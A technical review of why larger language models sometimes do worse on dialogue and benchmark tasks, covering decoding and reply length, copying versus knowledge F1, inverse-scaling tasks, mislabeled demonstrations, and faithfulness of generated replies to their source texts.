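In the same kind of test, judges preferred the 2.7B-parameter model to the 90M-parameter one only 57% of the time, which wasn't statistically significant. So changing the minimum length affected judges' preferences far more than a thirtyfold difference in size, even though the two models also differed in vocabulary and training.

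Judges may prefer replies of a different length from those that score highest on F1. For example, listeners' replies in Empathetic Dialogues average 13.5 tokens, so a 20-token minimum could make a chatbot more engaging but lower its F1 on that dataset.

### Decoding and the OPT comparison

In the OPT comparison, Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding with a 32-token maximum for OPT-175B, and beam search with BlenderBot's 20-token minimum for the smaller models. This difference could explain some of OPT-175B's lower F1, but the paper doesn't report reply lengths or a rerun with matched settings.

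Other experiments give a rough idea of how much the decoding method can affect scores. In their work on retrieval, Shuster and colleagues scored the same 0.4B BART models on Wizard of Wikipedia with several decoding methods. Two of these methods pick each token at random from a shortlist. Top-k sampling uses the $k$ most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling uses the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

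| Decoding | F1, no retrieval | KF1, no retrieval | F1, with retrieval | KF1, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20.9 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 26.5 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

OPT-175B used greedy decoding, not random sampling. The closest setting tested was nucleus sampling with p = 0.3, where the shortlist often contains only the most probable token. Without retrieval, switching from beam search to that setting lowered F1 by just 0.3 points, while OPT-175B trailed BlenderBot by 3.7 points on the same dataset. Only the more random setting of p = 0.9 produced a drop of similar size, at 3.8 points.

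This suggests that greedy decoding alone doesn't explain OPT-175B's loss on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence is indirect because BART was fine-tuned on that dataset. A model without fine-tuning may be more likely to ramble or repeat itself, and so may benefit more from BlenderBot's length and repetition rules.

Roller and colleagues' human evaluations also suggest that the number of partial replies matters less than the length rule. Judges preferred replies generated with ten partial replies to those generated with one by 55% to 45%, but the difference wasn't significant.

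Decoding can also change which of two systems wins. Roller and colleagues compared their 90-million-parameter chatbot with a system that picks its replies from a stock of human-written ones. The chatbot won 33% of comparisons without a minimum reply length and 71% with the 20-token minimum. The first test used conversations that each system had with itself and the second used conversations with people, but Roller and colleagues say the main difference was the longer replies.

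### Copying the source raises KF1

A reply that copies its source gets a perfect KF1, however awkward it sounds in conversation. Suppose someone writes "I saw a hummingbird this morning!" and the source sentence is "Most hummingbirds beat their wings about fifty times every second." The reply "Lucky you! I read they flap fifty times every second" gets only 0.40, although most people would probably prefer it to a copy of the source sentence.

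Komeili and colleagues showed this trade-off without changing model size. They trained a 0.4B BART chatbot on two tasks, writing the human reply and reproducing the source text the human had selected, and varied the balance between them:

| Weight on reproducing the source | F1 | KF1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.9 | 6.9 | 16.4 |
| 33% | 15.2 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 9.5 | 19.4 |

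As KF1 rose, F1 fell by more than a third. Komeili and colleagues presume that the lower F1 reflects worse conversation.

Human ratings show the same pattern. Shuster and colleagues compared several chatbots built on the same 0.4B BART model. Those with higher KF1 were much more likely to seem knowledgeable (a correlation of 0.94) but tended to be less engaging (−0.66). F1 had almost no correlation with engagingness (0.1). These figures are rough because they come from a few chatbots, with 100 rated replies for each.

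A lower KF1 can therefore mean that a larger model copies less and converses better, or that it makes less use of the source. On the Wizard of Wikipedia validation data used by Shuster and colleagues, human replies have a KF1 of 35.9. BART scored 61.2 when it received the correct source sentence, so it was copying far more than people do, and a drop from that level could be an improvement.

That explanation works less well for one result in the same paper. Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot models of 0.4 and 3 billion parameters to retrieve their own Wikipedia passages. The larger model had better perplexity but lower KF1, scoring 20.2 against the smaller model's 23.2 on familiar topics and 18.7 against 20.5 on new ones. Both models scored well below the human level, so the larger model's lower scores put it further from that level.

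The larger model had the same F1 as the smaller one on familiar topics (21.1) and a higher F1 on new ones (20.9 versus 19.9). The result on new topics looks like a trade-off between using the source and sounding natural, but on familiar topics the larger model had a lower KF1 with no gain in F1. Shuster and colleagues suggest that it may be relying on its conversational fluency instead of the retrieved knowledge.

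### The 2026 study of brevity

Length might also make larger models' responses worse, not just lower their scores. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* argues that larger models sometimes write too much and reach wrong answers as a result. The study tested problem solving, not dialogue.

The evaluation tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics). Every model used greedy decoding and the same prompts.

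For each problem, the study compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with that of large ones (70 billion or more). Large models did better on 48.1% of problems. Small models did better on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points. On those 115, large models' answers averaged 202 tokens and small models' averaged 127.

Three small and four large models then answered those 115 problems with three sets of prompts. The first set was the original prompts. The second, "brief" set asked for under 50 words in mathematics, at most 10 words on BoolQ, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The third set asked for only the answer.

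| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompts cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. Small models were still ahead overall. The reversal in the paper's title happened on two of the five benchmarks:

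| Benchmark | Selected problems | Small models' lead, original prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

GSM8K and MMLU-STEM together contributed only 24 problems. The large models' lead of 7.7 points on GSM8K amounts to one problem out of 13, and their lead on MMLU-STEM amounts to fewer than two out of 11.

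The 115 problems were chosen afterwards because the small models did better on them, which considerably weakens the paper's claim that their lead on all 115 is a sign of a systematic effect. If two equally good students take a long test and a teacher picks out the questions that only the first got right, that student will look far stronger on them, but the lead will probably shrink if both answer reworded versions. Similarly, the large models may have done worse on some of the 115 problems by chance.

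Almost any new prompt might therefore have narrowed the gap. Repeating the original prompt can't rule this out, because greedy decoding should give nearly the same answers each time. The study needed a reworded prompt with no length limit, but didn't include one. Luck should also have inflated the small models' scores on these problems, yet those scores fell by only 3.1 points with the brief prompts, which counts against chance as the full explanation.

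The brief prompts may also have made answers easier to score. On multiple-choice problems, they included an instruction to answer with a letter, which the original prompt lacked. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice. In a manual check of 200 random responses, the program had extracted the answer correctly in 98.5% of them. Extraction errors could still be more common on problems selected because large models had scored badly on them.

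The paper says 11 models had at least 70 billion parameters, but its model list includes only four that large, all from the Llama family. Two of the "large" models in the follow-up experiment had 32 billion and 67 billion parameters. The large models were chosen partly because they showed the effect more strongly, so the paper calls its 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound. The experiment also didn't try brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where shorter answers might have hurt the large models.

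The study makes it plausible that long answers cause some errors in large models, but doesn't establish how many. The finding may not carry over to dialogue, because a conversation rarely has one correct reply and the other person may want a longer one.

### When human judges prefer the smaller model

Human judges sometimes rank systems differently than automatic measures do. In the ConvAI2 competition, which Dinan and colleagues describe, the team that led on every automatic measure came second with human judges. The team the judges ranked first had an F1 of 17.8, compared with 19.5 for the runner-up.

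A later human evaluation also reversed the F1 ranking, which had put BlenderBot ahead of OPT-175B. In the BlenderBot 3 tests, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked only 24.8% of the original BlenderBot's replies as good, a smaller share than for OPT-175B with or without demonstrations. But the task often required information from the internet. BlenderBot could not search for it, as *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) notes, while OPT-175B could. Access to search may explain the change in ranking as much as the switch from F1 to human judges does.

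But word overlap can't explain every reversal. The same crowdworkers preferred SeeKeR, with 3 billion parameters, to few-shot OPT-175B, although fine-tuning gave SeeKeR an advantage. Roller and colleagues' judges chose the 2.7B BlenderBot over the 9.4B version 56% of the time, and they compared whole conversations without a reference reply. Decoding could have contributed to that result, because both models used settings chosen on the smaller one.

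That result doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation between perplexity and human ratings in the Meena paper. The Meena raters judged whether replies were sensible and specific, which Roller and colleagues say is closely related to how human a chatbot seems. The 9.4B model did about as well as the smaller model on seeming human and fell behind only on engagingness.

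## Inverse scaling and the examples in the prompt

Larger models could write worse replies, even when the scoring is fair, if they respond differently from smaller ones to the demonstrations and instructions in a prompt. Much of the evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues. They sorted its 11 winning tasks by four possible causes of inverse scaling: memorised text that overrides the instructions, imitation of bad patterns in the training data, an easier task that distracts from the real one, and misleading demonstrations.

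None of these tasks involves writing a reply. In ten of them, the model chooses between given answers by assigning one a higher probability, and in the other it is scored by its loss on a fixed text. The dialogue examples below for each cause are therefore inferences, not results.

The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for Google's PaLM models on one task for each cause. Random guessing would score about 50% on all four tasks.

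| Proposed cause | Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Imitation | Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Distractor task | NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Misleading demonstrations | Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |

The 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion each, so only comparisons among the models from 8B upwards isolate the effect of model size.

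### Memorised text that overrides the instructions

In the Redefine task, a model must answer a question using a new meaning for a familiar word or symbol. One prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must give its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that falls back on the usual meaning will choose 3. PaLM's accuracy fell by 20.6 points between the 8B and 540B models. In every model family with results on this task, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

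Another task, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to choose the usual ending, "fonder". This problem lasted longer than most, with GPT-4 scoring below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

In a dialogue, someone might mention that their dog is called Tiger and later ask how much Tiger should eat. A larger model could associate "Tiger" with big cats more strongly than a smaller one does, and answer as if the question were about a tiger. Strong associations could also lead a model to ignore a source text that contradicts what it learned in training.

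### Imitation of bad patterns

Modus Tollens tests a simple form of logic. The prompt contains two premises: if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and John doesn't have a dog. The model has to answer whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The correct answer is yes, but people often get this kind of question wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake. In most model families, small models scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%.

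However, small models' high scores don't show that they were good at logic. The correct answer to every question in the dataset is "Yes", so a model that always prefers "Yes" gets 100%.

TruthfulQA is a more convincing example of imitation. It has over 800 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief. According to Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, larger models generally gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. But Wei and colleagues point to a result on a version of TruthfulQA in which performance fell and then rose as models got larger, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on human preferences reversed the trend for common misconceptions.

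A user could easily ask a chatbot a question like those in TruthfulQA, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A larger model without further training might be more likely than a smaller one to repeat the myth that it does.

Imitation could also affect the style of a reply. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which Codex, a model for writing code, continued programs that contained subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but their performance dropped more than that of smaller versions when the prompt had bugs than when it was clean. Similarly, a larger dialogue model might be better at matching the quality of a dull or careless conversation, which would make its replies worse than they could be, though not necessarily worse than a smaller model's.

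### An easier task that distracts from the real one

NeQA adds "not" to multiple-choice questions. For example, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answer mostly at random. Somewhat larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they confidently choose "dog" and score below chance. A model that also handles the negation should do well, which would produce a U-shaped curve.

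Communications of the ACM describes a related study by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen, who tested models including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J on more than 900 sentences. After "few squirrels gather", the word "nails" makes more sense than "nuts", but models had trouble with such sentences, and larger ones did worse. Michaelov thinks larger models are no worse at understanding "few" but are better at learning that squirrels and nuts go together, and that this association outweighs the effect of "few".

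In a dialogue, the equivalent would be suggesting a sushi restaurant to someone who has just said they no longer eat fish. A smaller model might avoid this mistake simply by giving a vaguer reply.

### Misleading demonstrations

The demonstrations in Hindsight Neglect are all correct, but they share a pattern that doesn't hold for the final question. Each describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. In all ten demonstrations, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks the pattern. In one case, a player has a 94% chance of losing \$50 and a 6% chance of winning \$5, and happens to win. The expected value is

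$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

so taking the bet was a mistake. A model that learned "winning means it was the right decision" gets this wrong. PaLM 8B scored only 20.0%, far below chance, while PaLM 540B scored 88.3%.

In the Repetitive Algebra task, the first nine demonstrations have the same answer as the final question, but the last one has a different answer. The Anthropic, GPT-3 and Gopher models got worse with size, apparently because larger models copied the most recent answer. PaLM, however, improved with size from 22.0% to 90.6%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this bias towards recent text could lead a chatbot to focus on the latest messages and neglect earlier ones.

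This cause is the most relevant of the four to few-shot dialogue because it depends on the demonstrations. If every demonstration happens to pair good news with congratulations, a larger model might pick up the pattern more readily than a smaller one and congratulate someone whose dog is ill.

### Larger models and a single demonstration

In the main reply to the contest, Wei and colleagues found that only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling in PaLM models, while six became U-shaped. They suggest that mid-sized models can do only the distractor task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They apply this explanation to all 11 tasks, whereas McKenzie and colleagues apply it to four. Neither paper tests its explanation directly, so the four causes are best treated as hypotheses.

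The 1B model's shorter training affects how to interpret the PaLM curves. Without that model, three of the six U-shaped tasks (Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction) improve with size. Of the four inverse tasks, only Redefine and Into the Unknown are clearly worse at 540B than at 8B. But training length can't explain every case of inverse scaling. The Anthropic models in the contest showed strong inverse scaling on Hindsight Neglect even though they all trained on 400 billion tokens.

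Wei and colleagues then added one demonstration to each prompt, drawn at random from the same task. None of the four remaining inverse trends survived. These are the results for three of the tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations added | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | None | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine | One | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Into the Unknown | None | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
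| Into the Unknown | One | 49.3% | 50.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | None | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | One | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |

Into the Unknown requires the model to choose which of two facts would help answer a question, and Pattern Matching Suppression requires it to give a repeating pattern an unexpected ending. The fourth task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model ignores a command hidden in the text it should be copying. One demonstration cut the 540B model's loss on Prompt Injection from 1.7 to 0.4, but the largest model still did slightly worse than the smallest on both that task and Into the Unknown.

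The choice of demonstration also mattered. In another version of the experiment, every question in a task came with the same hand-written demonstration. PaLM 540B scored 0.2% on Pattern Matching Suppression, and performance still fell as models grew larger. Adding step-by-step reasoning to that demonstration raised the score to 52.2%.

McKenzie and colleagues tested three model families with up to 72 demonstrations. More demonstrations improved the scaling trend on most tasks, but inverse scaling persisted in some cases, such as Gopher models on Redefine. On Sig Figs, a task about rounding numbers, demonstrations made every model worse. On Resisting Correction, which asks models to copy sentences without fixing their errors, accuracy rose at first but fell with the two largest numbers of demonstrations.

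GPT-4, from 2023, is the newest model in these results. It did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown, Repetitive Algebra and Hindsight Neglect, but badly on Memo Trap. These results don't show how models from 2025 or 2026 would do on the same tasks.

### How many demonstrations to give

One demonstration can remove an inverse trend, but the effect of adding more varies by task, and possibly by model size.

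San Joaquin and Haroen (2022), in *Understanding How Model Size Affects Few-shot Instruction Prompting*, tested eight models on DeltaWords, a dataset of 300 questions. Each question gives a sentence with one adjective marked, and the model has to choose the version of the sentence that replaces the adjective with its opposite. For "Rick grew up in a troubled household", the correct choice has "untroubled". Four of the models were from the OPT family, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and four were InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

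With no demonstrations, accuracy was about the same at every size. With one or two, the largest InstructGPT model did worst. The largest OPT model outperformed all the smaller OPT models only with ten demonstrations. Overall, adding demonstrations helped larger models more than smaller ones, though the second-largest InstructGPT model did slightly better with two than with ten.

San Joaquin and Haroen suggest that larger models need more demonstrations to overcome the sentence patterns they have memorized. The correct choice often sounds odd, so a model that more strongly favors natural sentences would do worse. They call the inverse trend weak, and with only 300 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. OpenAI also hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT models, or enough about their training to show that they differed only in size.

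In dialogue, the best number of demonstrations seems to depend on what the prompt contains. Madotto and colleagues found that more demonstrations usually helped their prompted models. On Empathetic Dialogues, for example, GPT-J did best with 17, the most they could fit. On Wizard of Wikipedia, however, it did best with one and got steadily worse as they added more, up to four. On Wizard of the Internet, a second demonstration did not help.

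In these two datasets, each demonstration comes with source texts of its own. This suggests a few possible reasons for the drop:

- The model might use a fact from a demonstration's source instead of the current one.
- Extra demonstrations might make the current source a smaller part of the prompt, and so easier to overlook.
- One demonstration might be enough to show the format, leaving little for the others to add.

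The third reason explains why more demonstrations wouldn't help, but not why they would hurt. A simple test of the first reason would be to count how often replies contained facts from the wrong source.

The paper is less clear about a third dataset, DialKG, whose replies draw on a database of linked facts. Its summary lists DialKG among the tasks where one demonstration worked best. In the detailed results, larger models with more demonstrations had higher word-overlap scores, but scores for whether the source supported the reply varied widely.

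Madotto and colleagues don't discuss whether extra demonstrations hurt larger models more than smaller ones. That comparison would show whether their finding helps explain inverse scaling or is a problem with long prompts for models of any size.

### Demonstrations with wrong labels

Several studies have tested how much models learn from demonstrations by giving them wrong ones. These studies mostly use classification tasks, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative", because a wrong label is easy to create.

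*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. It tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, using two scoring methods for each model. Accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered it more, typically by 3 to 16 points. Demonstrations therefore seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs, the possible labels and the format looked like.

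A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023) reported a much bigger effect in some large models. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, but still scored the answers against the correct labels. When all the labels were flipped, accuracy for text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy for small models barely changed, because their answers followed the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" rather than the demonstrations.

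Differences in the labels and models help reconcile these results. Flipped labels are always wrong, but when there are two possible labels, a random one is still right about half the time. The largest model in Min and colleagues' study was the original 175B GPT-3, and Jerry Wei and colleagues found that flipped labels could lower GPT-3 models' accuracy to chance but not below it.

Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore count even the 175B GPT-3 as a "small" model, which makes their claim about size partly circular. Their PaLM results are better evidence, because those models had the same training data and differed only in size. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the versions Google had fine-tuned on instructions never fell below chance. This training therefore made the models less likely to follow demonstrations that contradicted the usual meaning of the labels.

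*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse if the model could do the task at all.

These results seem to conflict with those from Redefine and Memo Trap, where larger models relied more on what they had memorised. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave the models 16 demonstrations of each label, while the standard Redefine prompt has none. Adding one demonstration raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on Redefine by 25 points. Larger models may memorise more strongly but also be better at overriding what they memorised when the prompt provides enough evidence.

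Following flipped labels can be the right behaviour, since a user may want an unusual labelling. But when the demonstrations are wrong by accident, the model that learns the most from them will perform worst.

### Why larger models might pick up more noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. In its simplest example, each demonstration pairs a list of numbers with a weighted sum of those numbers. The model must work out the weights from the demonstrations and apply them to a new list.

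The lists vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. Shi and colleagues represent a model's size by how many of these directions it can use. They prove that the best small model uses only the directions with the most variation. A larger model uses more directions, including some that may be irrelevant.

Suppose the answer depends only on the $r$ directions that the small model uses, while the larger model uses $r'$. If both models trained on long enough prompts, the larger model's extra error is approximately

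$$\text{extra error} \approx \frac{r' - r}{M}\left(S + \sigma^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $S$ is the variance of the correct answers and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors in the labels. If the larger model uses two extra directions, and $S$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, its extra squared error is 2 with two demonstrations but only 0.2 with 20. With just a few demonstrations, the larger model finds patterns in the irrelevant directions that are there only by chance. This happens even if every label is correct, though wrong labels make it worse.

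In this example, the larger model may do better despite the noise if the answer depends on a direction that the small model does not use.

Shi and colleagues get a similar result for a slightly more complex model, whose size is its number of attention heads, the parts that relate different pieces of the input. If the small model covers 4 important features and the large one covers all 64, the expected squared effect of noise on the small model is 3/7 of that on the large one.

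They also tested Llama models on five classification datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Larger models did better when the labels were correct, but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. In a separate test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into film reviews and measured the models' attention. The 13B Llama 2 model attended mainly to the original review, while the 70B model attended to both the review and the inserted sentence. This fits the theory, but attention alone doesn't show that the irrelevant sentence changed the model's answers.

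The formula may explain the DeltaWords results, because the larger model's disadvantage shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. It doesn't explain why GPT-J did worse with more demonstrations on Wizard of Wikipedia. Real dialogue demonstrations contain names, topics and habits of style that may be irrelevant to the next reply, so a larger model could plausibly pick up more of them. But the theory covers only models with one or two layers and tasks with a single correct answer, so applying it to dialogue generation requires considerable extrapolation.

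### Wrong replies in persona dialogue

Min and colleagues thought that correct demonstrations might matter little for writing tasks as well, but didn't test it. Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, ran a similar experiment on Chinese conversations in which the model plays a character. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Ernie, a model from Baidu. In one condition, they replaced the final reply in each demonstration with a random reply from another conversation. A separate model, which they had trained to agree with expert ratings, scored the quality of the results:

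| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character description and conversation only | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.345 |
| With five demonstrations | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.487 |
| With five demonstrations, wrong replies | 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.412 |
| With written instructions, no demonstrations | 0.191 | 0.476 | 0.519 |

The wrong replies significantly lowered quality for GPT-4 and Ernie, removing about half the benefit of the demonstrations. They made no significant difference to GPT-3.5, which had gained little from the correct replies.

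The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. Quality was lowest when all five demonstrations repeated the conversation the model had to continue, each with a different expert reply. GPT-3.5 scored 0.094 with these demonstrations, which was worse than with none. Randomly chosen demonstrations worked much better, and adding more of them generally improved the replies. This agrees with Madotto and colleagues' results on PersonaChat, where the prompts also had no encyclopedia text. Written instructions still worked better than five demonstrations for all three models.

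The test used only six characters, and the three models differ in training and presumably also in size. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fits the idea that larger models learn more from their demonstrations, including the mistakes in them. Even so, GPT-4 scored higher with wrong replies in its demonstrations than GPT-3.5 did with correct ones.

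## Checking whether the model follows its source or its memory

Xu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, provide the clearest evidence that larger models follow their sources less closely in dialogue. Their larger models were better at predicting what people wrote, but a smaller share of their generated replies followed from the source text. The researchers tuned every model on Wizard of Wikipedia and put no demonstrations in the input, so this is not a few-shot result. It still bears on the few-shot cases because it compares replies generated by similar models of three sizes.

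### How the entailment score fell with size

The three GPT-style models had 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. Each generated the wizard's reply from the topic, the conversation so far and the gold Wikipedia sentence. Xu and colleagues tuned the models in three ways. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Adapter tuning freezes the original weights and inserts small trainable layers between the existing ones. Prefix tuning also freezes the original weights, but learns vectors that each layer processes like extra tokens at the start of the input.

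They used either 5,000 or 74,000 training examples with each method, which makes six settings. These are the shares of replies that the classifier judged to follow from the gold sentence and the conversation:

| Training examples | Method | 357M | 1.3B | 8.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Prefix | 81.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| 5,000 | Adapter | 80.0% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
| 5,000 | Full fine-tuning | 75.1% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
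| 74,000 | Prefix | 78.8% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 74,000 | Adapter | 76.7% | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| 74,000 | Full fine-tuning | 76.2% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

The score fell with each increase in model size in all six settings. The largest model scored between 4.2 and 6.7 points lower than the smallest, depending on the setting. The test set has roughly 3,800 wizard replies, so chance would typically move the gap between two models by about one point. A few of the drops between adjacent sizes could be noise, but the overall decline almost certainly isn't.

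Perplexity, by contrast, improved with model size. With the full training set and prefix tuning, it fell from 8.35 to 6.99 to 6.06 on conversations about new topics, and the other two methods gave similar figures. It also improved with size in all six settings on CMU-DoG, a dataset of conversations about films that none of the models had been tuned on.

This is a fairly clean comparison of sizes. Within each method, the models had the same examples, number of passes through them and learning rate. The adapters and prefixes grew with the models, from 5 million added weights to 33 million, but scores also fell with full fine-tuning, which adds no weights. Xu and colleagues didn't search for the best settings at each size, so some of the drop could come from settings that suited the smaller models better.

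### Two explanations and how to separate them

Xu and colleagues suggest two causes but test neither. First, many human replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia training data contain information that isn't in the source, and models learn to add such information too. Second, larger models store more knowledge about the world, so they have more to add from memory.

Suppose the source gives only the height of the Eiffel Tower. If a model replies "I climbed it last summer!", it probably learned this habit from human wizards. If it says that the tower opened in 1889, it is using its memory, though it may have learned from human wizards that adding such facts is welcome.

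The training-data explanation accounts for the effect of size only if larger models learn the habit more thoroughly. Their lower perplexity makes this plausible. The differences between tuning methods also fit this idea, since prefix tuning had the best entailment score at every size and usually the worst perplexity.

The effect of more training data fits this explanation less well. According to the paper's text, entailment scores fell when the number of examples rose from 5,000 to 74,000. That is true of prefix and adapter tuning, but with full fine-tuning the scores rose at all three model sizes. If unsupported human replies were the whole problem, training on fifteen times as many of them shouldn't have raised the scores. One possible reason is that full fine-tuning on only 5,000 examples overfits, as Xu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper, and that overfitted models write worse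 replies for other reasons.

Two experiments could help separate the explanations:

- **Correct the training data.** Tune each size of model on replies that the source fully supports. If larger models were imitating unsupported replies, the drop with size should disappear. This test has a weakness, because supported replies also teach a model to keep its remembered facts to itself. A drop that disappeared wouldn't rule out memory as part of the cause.
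- **Contradict the model's memory.** Replace a fact in the source with a false one and count how often each model gives the original fact anyway. A model that does so must be using its memory, and personal remarks can't affect the count.

Other researchers have run versions of both, though never on the models in the NVIDIA study.

### Unsupported replies in the training data

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) checked how often human-written replies went beyond the source. Two linguists read 200 training replies from each of three datasets. They counted a reply as unsupported if the source didn't back up everything in it, even if the reply was true. They also counted opinions and personal experiences as unsupported.

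| Dataset | Entirely unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% |

Crowdworkers then judged 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies and found that an even higher share, 74.4%, were unsupported. In all three datasets, more than half of the unsupported replies involved disclosure, the linguistic term for sharing thoughts, feelings or experiences. The writers also added facts of their own, some true and some false. This is unsurprising, because they were having a conversation and had little reason to stick closely to the text.

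The linguists also judged replies from models that had trained on these datasets. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote unsupported replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations 81.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for people. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the problem.

That result fits poorly with the training-data explanation. If a small model is less faithful than people are, a larger model that imitates people more closely should be more faithful than the small one. Closer imitation lowers faithfulness only when the smaller model is more faithful than people.

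*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter et al., 2021) introduced the entailment measure that the NVIDIA study adapted. Its classifier labelled 23% of the human replies in the training data as following from the source, compared with 34.9% of the replies from the paper's fine-tuned GPT-2. The linguists, however, rated GPT-2's replies as less faithful than the human ones.

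Xu and colleagues don't report what human replies would score in the NVIDIA setup. The 23% can't be used instead, because Rashkin and colleagues showed their classifier only the source sentence and not the conversation. Closer imitation of human replies could explain the whole drop in score as models get larger if human replies scored well below 70%, but none of it if they scored above 80%.

### Training on corrected replies

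In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) built a cleaner dataset by having ten trained workers rewrite the unsupported replies in part of Wizard of Wikipedia. In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally claimed to love surfing. In the edited reply, it says it is a bot and can't surf, then gives a fact about surfers from the source. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original dataset.

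Training on the corrected replies made a large difference. Human judges rated replies from two versions of T5, one trained on each dataset:

| T5 trained on | Unsupported, FaithDial test set | Unsupported, original test set | Engagingness, FaithDial test set (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 48.0% | 1.72 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 24.2% | 2.33 |

The corrected data roughly halved the share of unsupported replies, even though FaithDial is only about a third the size of the original dataset. Judges also found the replies more engaging. Word overlap with the source, measured by KF1, fell only slightly, from 61.7 to 59.2, so KF1 alone would not have shown the improvement.

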